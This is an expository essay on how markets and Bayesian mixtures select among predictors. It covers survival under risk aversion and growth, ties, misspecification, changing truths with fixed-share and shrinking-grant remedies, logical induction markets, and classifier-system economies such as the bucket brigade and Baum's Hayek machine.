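The survival index leaves out attitudes to risk because total endowment is bounded. Blume and Easley show what happens if it instead grows at a constant rate *g*, measured in logarithms, and each trader has a constant relative risk aversion γ. The index then has an extra term:

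(1 − γ) × *g*

When people expect to consume more in the future, extra future consumption is worth less to them. This effect is stronger for people with a higher γ, so in a growing economy they save less and tend to lose wealth to others. In a shrinking economy, a higher γ is an advantage.

Even modest growth can outweigh an error in beliefs. Suppose two equally patient traders bet on the 0.6 coin. One knows the true probability and has γ = 2, while the other thinks the coin is fair and has logarithmic utility. The correct trader wins if total endowment is constant, but the mistaken trader wins if it grows by more than about 2 per cent per toss. Blume and Easley point out that the extra term would matter even in an economy with no uncertainty. Here γ matters because it reflects how willing people are to postpone consumption, so calling it "risk aversion" is misleading.

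Muraviev's *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (2012) finds a similar pattern among investors who compare their consumption with a standard of living based on the economy's past. In a growing economy, the investor with the lowest effective risk aversion survives. When γ is above one, caring more about that standard lowers an investor's effective risk aversion and so helps them survive.

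If all traders have the same γ, the extra term cancels and the outcome again depends on patience and accuracy. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2017) shows more generally that markets eliminate inferior forecasters if either endowments or relative risk aversion is bounded, but that this result doesn't extend to a much broader class of economies.

*Market selection in large economies* (Massari, 2019) reviews models in which people consume only at the end. In these models, traders with inaccurate beliefs can be eliminated from the market and still affect prices permanently. Prices can stay wrong if these traders were overconfident about assets that pay out only in extremely unlikely events.

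All these effects occur only in markets, because a mixture's weights always add up to one and its hypotheses involve no choice about when to consume.

### Crowds in which someone is always lucky

Massari also constructs an economy with complete markets and constant total endowment in which the traders with correct beliefs lose everything. An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. In each period, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Skilled traders see what is in the urn before each draw, so they always know the true probability of red. Each unskilled trader has a fixed belief about that probability, and together their beliefs cover every value between 0 and 1. All of them are wrong, because the true probability keeps changing. All traders are equally patient and have the same γ.

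With γ = 1, the unskilled traders together form a Bayesian mixture. If wealth starts out evenly spread over their beliefs, the mixture's probability of red after *r* red balls in *t* draws is (*r* + 1)/(*t* + 2). This equals the proportion of red balls in the urn, so the two groups predict equally well and keep their shares of wealth.

When γ is below one, the skilled traders' share of consumption shrinks toward zero, because most unskilled traders think prices are badly wrong and save more to exploit the apparent bargains. Suppose γ is 0.5, the two groups start with equal consumption, and half the draws are red. The skilled group then consumes about 18 per cent as much as the unskilled group after 100 draws and 1.8 per cent as much after 10,000. When γ is above one, disagreement with the market makes the unskilled traders save less, and the skilled traders win.

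The unskilled trader who gets rich is lucky. The proportion of red balls eventually settles to a value that nobody could have known in advance, and the winner is whoever happened to believe in that value from the start. Prices come to reflect the winner's belief. By then the urn contains so many balls that one more hardly changes the proportion, so the winner's belief is nearly correct. Prices therefore end up accurate even though the market has driven out everyone with correct beliefs.

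This is consistent with the result that γ doesn't affect survival in a bounded economy. A trader who starts with an infinitesimal share can increase their consumption without limit, so γ matters for them as it does in a growing economy.

The effect is milder with finitely many traders. An earlier draft, *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!* (2014), considers *n* traders with different fixed beliefs and a second group of *n* Bayesians who start by giving those beliefs equal weight. If one of the beliefs is the most accurate, the Bayesians' consumption relative to the first group's settles at *n*^(1 − 1/γ). With 100 beliefs and γ = 0.5, the Bayesians survive in the formal sense but consume only 1 per cent as much as the first group.

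A mixture could partly imitate traders with γ = 0.5 by squaring every probability before it updates, but it would then overreact to evidence. Nothing in a mixture corresponds to the larger savings that let the unskilled group take over.

### People who die and are replaced

In the models so far, traders live forever. In Bouchaud and Farmer (2020), *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, traders live for about 50 years on average. When one dies, a newcomer with a random belief and a standard amount of wealth takes their place. Traders trade every week on a public signal that is either good or bad, and they all learn the same way, by moving their beliefs about 2 per cent of the way towards the latest outcome. The true probability of a good signal is the unweighted average of everyone's beliefs.

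All the traders have logarithmic utility and equal patience, so while they live, wealth and prices change as in the betting pool. The price is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs. It would equal the true probability if wealth were unrelated to beliefs, but traders who happened to hold the right belief at the right time are richer, so their current beliefs get more weight.

Bouchaud and Farmer simulated a million people over 300 years. Beliefs typically differed from the average by only about 4 percentage points, but this created very large differences in wealth. Much of the time, the probability implied by prices was within 1 per cent of the true one, but occasionally it was off by more than 15 per cent. Nobody in the model learns better than anyone else, so the rich are the people who made lucky bets.

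According to Bouchaud and Farmer, the result depends mainly on people dying. If everyone lived forever and gave equal weight to all past outcomes, they would eventually agree on the true probability. It matters less that beliefs determine the signal, since a signal that changed in the same way for some outside reason could produce the same prices.

Well-run firms can also be more likely to fail than others. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise the expected discounted value of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time. Firms that follow certain other rules have a chance of surviving forever and can attract new investment. If the newcomers are varied enough, nearly all the firms still in business after a long time are ones that did not maximise profits.

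A Bayesian mixture that adds hypotheses over time closely resembles a market that new predictors can enter. A new hypothesis with a small starting weight takes just as long to gain influence as the correct predictor that started with a thousandth of the money. If the mixture replaces its hypotheses sooner than that, it may drop the new one before its accuracy has much effect on the forecast.

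## When no predictor is right, or the right one changes

In most of the examples so far, at least one predictor had the true probabilities or could learn them, and those probabilities stayed the same. Learners can rarely count on either condition. If every predictor is wrong, the money still collects with one of them, even when a combination of them would forecast perfectly. If the true probabilities change, the predictor that used to be right may be so rich that the others need a very long time to catch up.

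### The nearest predictor takes everything

Suppose a coin is fair and the only two predictors give heads probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6. A mixture with a third of the weight on the first and two thirds on the second gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5. If the money starts in those proportions, Bayes' rule moves the price to 0.54 if the first toss is heads or 0.46 if it is tails, and later tosses move it further from 0.5.

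The relative entropy is 0.087 for the predictor at 0.3 and 0.020 for the one at 0.6, so the log of their wealth ratio moves in the second predictor's favour by 0.067 per toss on average. After 500 tosses, the predictor at 0.6 holds more than 99 per cent of the money in about 98 per cent of runs. From then on, the market's expected log loss stays about 0.020 per toss above the minimum, although a fixed mixture of the two predictors would have given the exact forecast.

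Easley and colleagues state the general result for a Bayesian with a finite list of models. If one model has the lowest relative entropy, its weight converges to one, whether or not it is correct. If that model isn't correct, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The Bayesian's mixture of models may be very good at first, but it always converges to a single model.

The predictor at 0.3 can't hold the price down because it bets too much. When the price of heads is close to 0.6, this predictor is right that heads is too expensive, but on a fair coin a Kelly bettor gains against that price only with a belief between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.3 it overshoots and loses money while betting on the correct side. (Fractional Kelly betting would tone down its stakes, which is how two wrong traders could share a market permanently.)

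Bayes' rule treats each predictor as a claim about the whole sequence and is meant to find the one that is true. A forecast that combines one third of one predictor's and two thirds of the other's is a separate claim, and it gets no weight unless someone adds it to the list. Such a predictor, which here would always report 0.5, would catch up with the one at 0.6 after about 225 tosses on average, even if it started with only 1 per cent of the money. A learner who doesn't know the right proportions can spread the money over all possible proportions. The learner then ends up with less than if they had known the right ones, by the usual amount for estimating one unknown number.

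"Nearest" here means lowest in relative entropy, which may not be the smallest difference in probability. Suppose an event happens 10 per cent of the time, and two predictors give it probabilities of 2 and 20 per cent. The first is off by 8 percentage points and the second by 10, but their relative entropies are 0.084 and 0.037 respectively, so the second ends up with all the money. Log loss heavily penalizes treating a fairly common event as nearly impossible.

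### Ties

If the predictors give a fair coin probabilities of heads of 0.4 and 0.6, they are equally far from the truth, and the log of their wealth ratio is a random walk with no drift, as it was in the market with the copier. If they start with equal wealth, the log of the second predictor's wealth divided by the first's is (heads − tails) × ln 1.5, where ln 1.5 is about 0.405.

After many tosses, one of two equally good predictors usually holds almost all the money, so the price is usually not near 0.5. This happens because the gap between heads and tails typically grows with the square root of the number of tosses, and a gap of 12 is enough to give the leader more than 99 per cent of the money.

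| Tosses | Chance that one predictor holds more than 99% |
|---|---|
| 100 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

The two predictors keep overtaking each other, but in the first 10,000 tosses they are exactly tied only about 79 times on average. The price is near 0.4 or near 0.6 most of the time, and it crosses the true value as it moves from one to the other.

An exact tie requires a coincidence, but a near tie looks like one for a long time. If the coin's true probability of heads were 0.505, the predictor at 0.6 would eventually win. But its average advantage is only 0.004 per toss, with a standard deviation of 0.405, so its accumulated advantage would take around 10,000 tosses to match the noise.

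Blume and Easley treat the question geometrically when there are more than two outcomes and more than two traders. In a market with three outcomes, each trader can be drawn as a point on a plane. The point's coordinates are two log-odds, the logarithm of the probability the trader gives the first outcome divided by the probability they give the third, and the same for the second outcome divided by the third. The record of outcomes is also a point on a plane, and its coordinates are the surpluses of the first and second outcomes over their expected numbers. When traders tie, the log of the wealth ratio between any two of them depends only on this record and on the line from one trader's point to the other's. The trader whose point lies furthest in the direction of the surplus has the most wealth.

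The smallest polygon containing all the traders' points has a trader at each corner. Each corner lies further out than every other point in some range of directions. When the surplus is large and points in one of those directions, the trader at that corner holds nearly all the wealth. The surplus wanders in all directions, so each corner trader's share comes arbitrarily close to one infinitely often. Equally patient traders who tie have the same relative entropy. In these coordinates, beliefs with the same relative entropy lie on a rounded curve with no straight stretches, so every one of these traders is at a corner.

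Differences in patience can put a trader inside the polygon. Suppose that the traders at 0.4 and 0.6 have a discount factor of 0.98 and that a third trader, who correctly believes the coin is fair, has one of about 0.960. The third trader's accuracy exactly offsets their impatience, so all three have the same survival index. With two outcomes the polygon is a line segment, and the correct trader is at its midpoint. If all three start with equal wealth and have logarithmic utility, the correct trader has a third of the wealth whenever the numbers of heads and tails are equal, about 8 per cent when they differ by 12 and about 0.2 per cent when they differ by 30. The correct trader's share returns to a third infinitely often but never exceeds it.

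With four or more outcomes, the correct trader in the middle may not recover. The surplus then wanders in at least three dimensions, and a random walk in three dimensions eventually leaves any region around its starting point and never comes back. Blume and Easley conclude that a trader in the interior almost surely vanishes in that case, even though no trader has a higher survival index. A trader on the edge of the polygon but not at a corner survives with a share that stays away from one. As a result, prices come close to each corner trader's belief again and again, and with four or more outcomes they may stop coming close to the true probabilities, even if some surviving trader knows them.

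### The market against its traders

Blume and Easley observe that, in their leading example, selection cannot make the market do better in the long run than its best-informed trader. This is true of the average loss per round, but a market of tied traders has a somewhat lower total loss than any trader you could name in advance.

Over 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the predictors at 0.4 and 0.6 each have an expected log loss about 204 higher than that of a predictor that gives heads 0.5. The mixture's expected loss is only about 189 higher. The mixture does better because its loss is never more than ln 2 above that of whichever predictor did better on the actual tosses, and nobody can know beforehand which one that will be. This advantage grows only with the square root of the number of tosses, so the advantage per toss approaches zero.

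This small advantage explains Massari's objection to comparing traders in pairs. Market prices reflect whoever is ahead at the moment, so they are harder to keep up with than any one fixed rival, and the trader who copies whoever is richest falls behind them. Blume and Easley's polygon can't show the copier's ruin because it applies only when every trader's beliefs stay the same from round to round.

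Massari gives a version of the copier's problem without any randomness. Heads and tails alternate, starting with heads. One trader always gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the other always gives it 1/3. The two traders have equal wealth at the start and after every second toss, so the copier averages their beliefs and gives the coming head a probability of 1/2. The head puts the first trader in the lead, so the copier adopts that trader's beliefs and gives the next toss, a tail, a probability of 1/3. The copier therefore gives the pair of tosses a probability of 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6, while each of the other traders gives it 2/3 × 1/3, or 2/9. The copier's wealth relative to either of them falls by a quarter every two tosses, and after 20 tosses it is down to 5.6 per cent of its starting value.

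Copying the *price* works better. After the head, the two original traders hold money in the ratio of two to one, so the price of tails is 4/9. A trader who adopts that price gives the pair of tosses a probability of 1/2 × 4/9, which is also 2/9, so the price copier stays level. Massari shows more generally that a price copier survives without ever taking over when all traders have logarithmic utility, the leaders keep changing, and beliefs remain distinct.

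When traders have other attitudes to risk, how much they save determines what happens to the price copier, as it did for the skilled traders who bet on the urn. The price copier ends up with all the wealth if everyone is more cautious than a Kelly bettor, and with none if everyone is bolder. In the second case no single trader beats the price copier, so comparing traders in pairs again fails to predict the outcome.

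Massari shows that prices remain roughly Bayesian even when the traders aren't Kelly bettors. In a bounded economy with complete markets and finitely many equally patient traders, the price of a claim on any long history stays within fixed factors of the discounted probability that a Bayesian mixture of their beliefs would give that history. Blume and Easley had conjectured this in 1993. Attitudes to risk can therefore distort prices, but only by a bounded factor, however long the history.

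### Outcomes that depend on the past

Most of the arguments above assume independent draws, so that average log losses converge by the law of large numbers. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) replaces independence with the weaker assumption that each hypothesis's extra log loss per round converges to a constant. The outcomes may depend on the past in complicated ways, and every hypothesis may be wrong. Under further conditions on the prior, the weight still concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest constant, and the weight of any other shrinks exponentially at a rate equal to the gap between its constant and the lowest, as in the betting pool.

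Shalizi's example is a sequence of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. The source has a hidden switch with two positions. In the first position, the source produces a zero or a one with equal probability, and a one moves the switch to the second position. There the source always produces another one, and the switch moves back. The best possible prediction depends on whether the current block of ones has an odd or even length so far, and the block may be longer than any fixed memory.

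The hypotheses are all the rules that forecast from some fixed number of recent outcomes, so all of them are wrong. The best forecast with no memory loses 0.174 per round compared with someone who can see the switch. The loss can fall to about 0.087 with a memory of two outcomes and 0.044 with four, and it halves again with every two outcomes added.

No hypothesis here is closest to the truth, because one with a longer memory always does better. The weight therefore eventually leaves every fixed length of memory and moves to longer ones, and the forecasts converge to the true probabilities even though no hypothesis on the list is right. Unlike the list in the fair coin example, with predictors at 0.3 and 0.6, this one contains hypotheses as close to the truth as one likes.

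The conditions on the prior rule out too much weight on hypotheses that together can fit any data. One example is the hypothesis that a particular sequence of a hundred outcomes will occur and then repeat exactly forever. If that sequence occurs, the hypothesis has predicted every outcome with certainty, but it is about to fail. If the list includes such a hypothesis for every possible opening sequence, of any length, one of them always has a perfect record so far. In a betting pool, these hypotheses would be bettors who stake everything on one long sequence, and whichever had been lucky so far could hold much of the money at any moment. Shalizi's conditions keep these bettors' starting wealth small, and how small it has to be depends on the process that generates the data. Shalizi found no way to guarantee convergence from the prior alone when every hypothesis is wrong.

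### When the truth changes

Suppose the earlier predictors at 0.6 and 0.4 bet on a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time for 500 tosses and 40 per cent of the time after that. During the first 500 tosses, the predictor at 0.6 gains an average of 0.081 in log wealth per toss on its rival. This puts it ahead by 40.5, which makes it about 400 million billion times as rich. After the change it loses 0.081 per toss on average, so the rival needs about 500 more tosses to draw level, give or take roughly 150.

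A predictor that had been right for a million tosses would keep control of the forecast for roughly a million more after the change. Easley and colleagues explain that the posterior at the moment of the change becomes the prior for the new period, with nearly all its weight on the old predictor. They prove that a single change can increase a Bayesian's total loss by an amount proportional to the number of rounds, even if every distribution that applies is on the Bayesian's list. In their example, a coin favours heads by three to one for the first two thirds of the game and tails by three to one for the rest, and the game ends while the Bayesian still favours heads.

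The guarantee for Bayes' rule still holds. Suppose the first 500 tosses contain 300 heads and the next 500 contain 200. Each predictor then has the same total log loss over the 1,000 tosses, as does the mixture, so the mixture's regret against the best single predictor is zero. But the best single predictor is the wrong benchmark here, because a bettor who followed the first predictor until toss 500 and then the second would have had a total log loss 40.5 lower.

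The simplest remedy is to stop any predictor from becoming too poor. If no share may fall below a thousandth, the richer predictor can lead by at most 999 to one. The poorer one then needs about 85 tosses (6.91 ÷ 0.081) to catch up, however long the richer one has been right. Someone has to supply the money that keeps the poorer predictor at a thousandth, and the remedies below differ in how they raise it.

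### A tax on every predictor

*Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) introduced a rule called fixed share. After each round's payouts, every predictor gives up a fraction α of its wealth, which the others split equally. Nearly all of this money comes from rich predictors and goes to poor ones. With two predictors and α = 0.001, neither predictor's share of the total wealth can fall below 0.001. A poor predictor usually has more than this minimum because it receives a transfer every round, so recovery tends to take fewer than 85 tosses.

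The rule is still Bayes' rule, applied to a longer list of bettors, one for every possible schedule, such as "follow the first predictor until toss 500 and then the second". *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) describes fixed share as a weighting over all such schedules, with a prior under which a schedule changes predictor after each round with probability α. A predictor's wealth is the combined wealth of all the schedules that currently follow it, and the tax is the money of the schedules that are about to leave it. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ schedules for two predictors and 1,000 tosses, but the learner only has to keep two totals, one for each predictor.

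This also gives the price of the insurance, since a mixture never loses more to one of its members than minus the logarithm of that member's starting share. For *N* predictors, *T* rounds and a schedule with *k* changes, the extra loss is at most

ln *N* + *k* ln(*N* − 1) + *k* ln(1/α) + (*T* − 1 − *k*) ln(1/(1 − α)).

*Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) writes Herbster and Warmuth's bound in an equivalent form. The first term is the ordinary loss from not knowing which predictor to start with. The second is the loss from not knowing which one takes over at each change, and it is zero when there are only two predictors. The last two terms are the loss from not knowing when the changes happen. The table gives the bound for two predictors and 1,000 tosses.

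| Tax rate α | Most it can lose to the best predictor if nothing changes | Most it can lose to the best schedule with one change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Bayes' rule) | 0.7 | no limit of this kind; 40.5 in the example |
| 1/10,000 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| 1/100 | 10.7 | 15.3 |

The limit is lowest when α matches the actual frequency of changes, but an error by a factor of ten in the cautious direction raises it only slightly. These limits hold for every sequence, and the extra loss in an ordinary run is usually much lower. For example, if the tax kept the wrong predictor at a tenth of the money, the price of heads would be 0.58 instead of 0.6, and the extra loss would be only 0.0008 per toss.

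A learner can also set the tax rate with a mixture, by dividing its money among many copies of the rule, each with a different α. Copies with better rates then gain a larger share of the money. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, shows that this automatic tuning adds the same loss as estimating the bias of a coin, which is roughly half the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 3.5 for 1,000 rounds. The method needs memory proportional to the number of predictors times the number of rounds.

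The extra loss of Herbster and Warmuth's second rule grows with the number of changes and the loss of the best schedule, but not with the length of the sequence. The rule requires the loss in each round to be at most one. Log loss is unbounded, so the rule does not carry over to betting.

A tax of 100 per cent is the opposite extreme from Bayes' rule. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) uses a version in which the fund pays out in fixed proportions, and a predictor may get some of its own money back. When the tax rate α is one, the shares return to those proportions after every round, so the learner becomes a fixed mixture. For the fair coin with predictors at 0.3 and 0.6, a full tax paid out as one third and two thirds would give the correct probability of 0.5 on every toss, while Bayes' rule would keep losing 0.020 per toss. Tax rates between zero and one trade the ability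 to pick out a good predictor against the ability to keep a good combination.

### A grant that shrinks

If the truth doesn't change, a fixed-share learner under a constant tax keeps giving a little weight to predictors that have long since proved wrong. Its loss relative to a correct bettor therefore grows in proportion to time, and in competition with such a bettor, its share of the wealth would eventually shrink toward zero.

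Easley and colleagues avoid this by making the transfers smaller over time. In round *t*, their learner applies Bayes' rule, adds 1/*t*² to every weight, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. In a market, this would be an equal grant to every predictor, funded by reducing everyone's holdings in proportion. Each predictor's first grant equals the whole market's wealth, so the earliest outcomes count for less than they should. But all the grants to one predictor add up to only about 1.64 times the market's wealth, and those after round 100 add up to about a hundredth of it.

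After *t* rounds, no predictor has much less than 1/*t*² of the money. The rival of a predictor that has been right for *t* rounds therefore starts its recovery at most about 2 ln *t* behind in log wealth, rather than an amount proportional to *t*. For the coin that changes from 0.6 to 0.4, recovering from the lowest possible share to an equal share takes approximately the following number of tosses.

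| Tosses before the change | Bayes' rule | Minimum share of 1/1,000 | Shrinking grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 85 | 153 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 85 | 227 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 85 | 341 |

Easley and colleagues show that if the true distribution stays the same, the regret stays below a constant with high probability, as it does for an ordinary Bayesian. If an adversary divides the *T* rounds into *n* periods and chooses a distribution from the learner's list for each, the regret against someone who knows the periods in advance is of order *n* ln *T*. Earlier algorithms for changing environments had similar guarantees for *n* periods, but their regret kept growing even when nothing changed.

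The proof compares a wrong model's weight with the size of the grant. While the weight is above *t*^(−3/2), the grant is negligible and the weight falls exponentially as usual. Once the weight is below that level, the grant can barely raise it, and it stays below *t*^(−4/3). These bounds have a finite sum, so the total loss they cause is also finite. Grants that shrank as 1/*t* would not have a finite sum. Grants that shrank exponentially would, but they would let the losing models' weights fall so low that recovery again took as long as the previous period had lasted.

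### Switching to a fallback

Transfers leave old predictors with some wealth, but they can't add a predictor that was never on the list. Easley and colleagues propose a second safeguard in case none of the models is right. The learner follows its Bayesian forecasts while simulating a no-regret algorithm on the same outcomes, and keeps a running total of how much more log wealth the algorithm would have gained. If the total exceeds a threshold, the learner permanently stops following the Bayesian forecasts.

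The threshold has to rise with time, because a correct Bayesian can fall behind by bad luck. At round *t* it is

*L* × √(2*t* ln(π²*t*²/(6δ*m*))),

where *m* is the smallest prior weight, δ is the chance of a false alarm that the learner will accept, and *L* is the largest gap that can open in one round. The proof imagines data from the Bayesian's own mixture. On such data nobody can expect to gain on the mixture, so a standard inequality limits the chance that the total ever gets so high. The true model makes up at least a fraction *m* of the mixture, so the chance under the true model is at most 1/*m* times as large.

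If δ is 1/*T*, where *T* is the total number of rounds, the rule has two guarantees. When the true distribution is on the list, there is a probability of at least 1 − 1/*T* that the learner never switches, and the chance of a false alarm adds at most *L* to its expected regret. On any sequence, its regret exceeds the fallback's by at most the final threshold plus *L*. The threshold grows slightly faster than √*T*, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

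These guarantees can take a long time to help. For the fair coin with predictors at 0.3 and 0.6, equal prior weights and a million tosses, the Bayesian falls behind by 0.020 log units per toss, but the rule's threshold is so high that the learner switches only after about 280,000 tosses. By then it has lost some 5,700 log units.

An ordinary mixture does much better here. Suppose the learner gives 99 per cent of its money to the Bayesian and 1 per cent to a fallback that starts with every bias of the coin equally likely. If the Bayesian is right, the mixture's total loss exceeds the Bayesian's by at most 0.01. If it isn't, the total loss exceeds the fallback's by at most ln 100, or 4.6, and the fallback catches up after roughly 350 tosses. Both limits are tighter than the switching rule's, and they follow from the same one-line bound as for any mixture. A bettor who can divide the money doesn't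 need a switching rule, though one is still useful to a learner that must commit to one strategy at a time.

### Small errors in updating

Easley and colleagues also consider a Bayesian who has two models, one of them correct, but makes small arithmetic errors when updating. In each round, a coin flip decides whether the learner gives the new observation slightly too much weight and its previous beliefs slightly too little, or the reverse. The error is a fraction η in either direction, so it averages out to zero. They prove that the learner's beliefs still never converge, and that its regret grows in proportion to time.

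The reason is the same as for the gambler who stakes too much. Each round multiplies the old log-odds between the two models by 1 − η or 1 + η. The average multiplier is one, but one round of each kind multiplies the log-odds by 1 − η², which is less than one. Old evidence therefore fades in a typical run, although its average influence stays the same. With errors of 10 per cent, it loses half its influence in about 138 rounds. The learner always relies mostly on recent outcomes, and a streak of misleading ones can reverse its beliefs.

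This result is less serious than it sounds when errors are very small. The theorem shows that regret grows in proportion to time, but it doesn't give the rate. Suppose one model gives heads a probability of 0.6, the other gives 0.5, and the first is correct. With errors of 10 per cent, the learner's memory covers around 200 rounds, which contain evidence worth about 4 log units, or odds of 60 to one. Chance fluctuations of about 2 log units regularly weaken such a lead and sometimes reverse it. With errors of 1 per cent, the memory covers around 20,000 rounds and the log-odds are about 400. A reversal would then take so extremely long that, although the learner's beliefs never strictly converge, no practical test could distinguish them from certainty.

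A learner that forgets also recovers faster when the truth changes, so errors of this kind give some of the protection of a tax, though nobody chose the rate. A betting pool that pays out correctly can't make these errors, because the payouts adjust each bettor's wealth without anyone having to work out how much weight the evidence deserves.

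## Learning systems built as internal markets

In a Bayesian mixture, money is only a way of describing the calculation, but some researchers have written programs whose parts have actual budgets, pay one another and go bankrupt. Bayes' rule applies best to markets that only make predictions. When the parts choose actions, the designer has to decide which of them earned the reward, and different formulas determine how their wealth changes.

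### A market in mathematical statements

Bayes' rule describes how to learn from observations, but it doesn't help someone who is unsure what follows from things they already know. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't computed the digit can't be that sure.

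Garrabrant and colleagues replace this standard with their market in shares that pay one dollar if a statement is true. The share prices are the reasoner's probabilities. Each day, a slow deductive process outputs more theorems. The traders are computer programs that look at the prices and place orders to buy or sell. Their running time may grow no faster than a polynomial in the number of days. A shorter version of the paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), points out that this particular limit isn't crucial.

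Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is stuck at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. Until the theorem is published, the trader might lose everything it has spent. Once it is published, each share is certain to be worth a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever and its risk stops growing. This trader exploits the market, which means that across the outcomes consistent with the theorems published so far, its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

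Shares can be profitable even if they never pay out. Suppose at least one of two statements must be true, but neither has a proof. Ten shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents a share, cost five dollars in total. Once deduction shows that at least one of the statements is true, the shares are together worth at least ten dollars.

Three procedures set the prices. The first scales down each trader's orders so that it can't lose more than its budget. The second adds up the orders of all the traders considered so far, and includes more traders each day. The third searches for prices at which this combined trader has almost nothing to gain. One can adjust prices by raising the price of each statement the combined trader buys and lowering the price of each statement it sells. Orders must change continuously with prices, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that some set of prices needs no adjustment.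 At those prices, the combined trader places no net order, except perhaps to buy at a dollar or sell at zero, where it can't make a profit. The program finds these prices approximately, and limits the combined trader's gain to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, which adds up to at most one dollar over all time.

The individual traders still win money from one another, and past winnings let a trader place larger orders. Wealthier traders therefore have more influence over prices, as in a betting pool.

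The wealth of Kelly bettors follows Bayes' rule exactly if they have consistent probabilities for every possibility. Suppose a calculation must give 0, 1 or 2. A trader gives these results probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the market prices are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. For each dollar of wealth, the trader buys 2.5 claims on 0, one claim on 1 and 0.4 claims on 2. A proof then rules out 2, and the prices of claims on 0 and 1 both double, to 0.4 and 0.6. The trader's claims are now worth 1.60 dollars. As in a Bayesian update, this is the total probability the trader gave to 0 and 1, which was 0.8, divided by the market's 0.5.

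But a trader with limited time can't have consistent probabilities for all mathematical statements, because it can't work out which combinations of truth values are possible. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore don't require traders to assign a probability to every statement. One of their traders compares the price of a statement with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. It does this without estimating whether the statement is true, and it stops trading once the two prices agree. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give every outcome a probability, so a mixture could include this trader only if the trader copied the mixture's own probabilities wherever it had none, which is equivalent to not betting.

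Logical induction has another link with Bayes in the limit. The universal semimeasure is roughly a Bayesian mixture of every computable way of predicting a sequence. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's limiting beliefs give any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability this mixture gives, so their log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most a constant, the same kind of bound that an ordinary mixture has. But the theorem concerns beliefs after unlimited time, and the paper's other guarantees also hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical", and it makes no decisions.

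### Paying the rule that came before

Learning to act is harder than learning to predict because the feedback is less complete. As the essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains, a prediction can be compared with what happened, but an action reveals only its own reward, not what the alternatives would have brought. A learner therefore can't score a rule whose advice it didn't take, whereas a Bayesian can score every predictor after every coin toss, including those with almost no weight. The reward may also arrive long after the action that produced it.

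In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland began work on classifier systems, collections of simple rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". When a rule's condition holds, the rule bids for the chance to act. Under a payment scheme Holland called the bucket brigade, a winning rule pays its bid to the rule that made its condition true, and the last rule in the chain collects the reward.

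Suppose rules A, B and C have to act in that order to earn a reward of 10. Each starts with no money and bids a tenth of its wealth. A pays its bid to the system because no rule acted before it. The table shows each rule's bid after repeated successful runs.

| Runs completed | A's bid | B's bid | C's bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| 60 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

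In the bucket brigade, the reward passes back along the chain until every rule's wealth approaches 100. Wealth grows by adding payments rather than by multiplying probabilities, as in Bayes' rule, and it levels off when a rule's income equals its bid. The bucket brigade can support several rules indefinitely if each does a necessary part of the job, whereas a mixture usually ends up relying on one predictor.

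It can also support rules that do nothing useful. Suppose a fourth rule sends B the same signal as A, at the same time, and B splits its payment between them. Each then receives 5 a run and ends up with a wealth of 50. Deleting the fourth rule wouldn't reduce the reward, but its presence halves what A can bid for its turn. *The Credit Assignment Problem* calls such rules parasites because they grow rich by activating useful rules without contributing anything.

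A simple rule is far too limited to work out which other rules it should pay. Some researchers dropped local payments and instead evolved whole sets of rules, selecting each set for its joint performance. This became known as the "Pittsburgh" approach, and Holland's as the "Michigan" approach. The Pittsburgh approach is closer to weighing complete hypotheses. Selection in a Michigan system resembles a firm promoting its best employees, while selection in a Pittsburgh system resembles customers choosing between firms. The Pittsburgh approach avoids parasites by giving up Holland's aim of learning during operation.

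### Baum's Hayek machine

Eric Baum tried to keep local payments by adding strict property rights to the economy's rules. He named the resulting program after Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that prices let people coordinate using knowledge that no central planner has. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) trace the market approach to Baum through Jürgen Schmidhuber, who let agents choose their own bids and required the total credit to stay constant when they paid one another.

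In the Hayek machine, agents trade a single right to act and collect any reward. The highest bidder buys the right from the current owner, acts, keeps any reward that follows and sells the right to the next auction's winner. An agent profits if the reward plus the resale price exceeds what it paid.

This removes the parasite's income. Suppose A leaves the task in a state for which B will bid 9.90. An agent that steps in between them without improving anything has to bid more, say 9.95, and can resell for only 9.90, so it loses 5 cents each time. Conservation of money also prevents agents from increasing their total wealth by paying one another in a circle.

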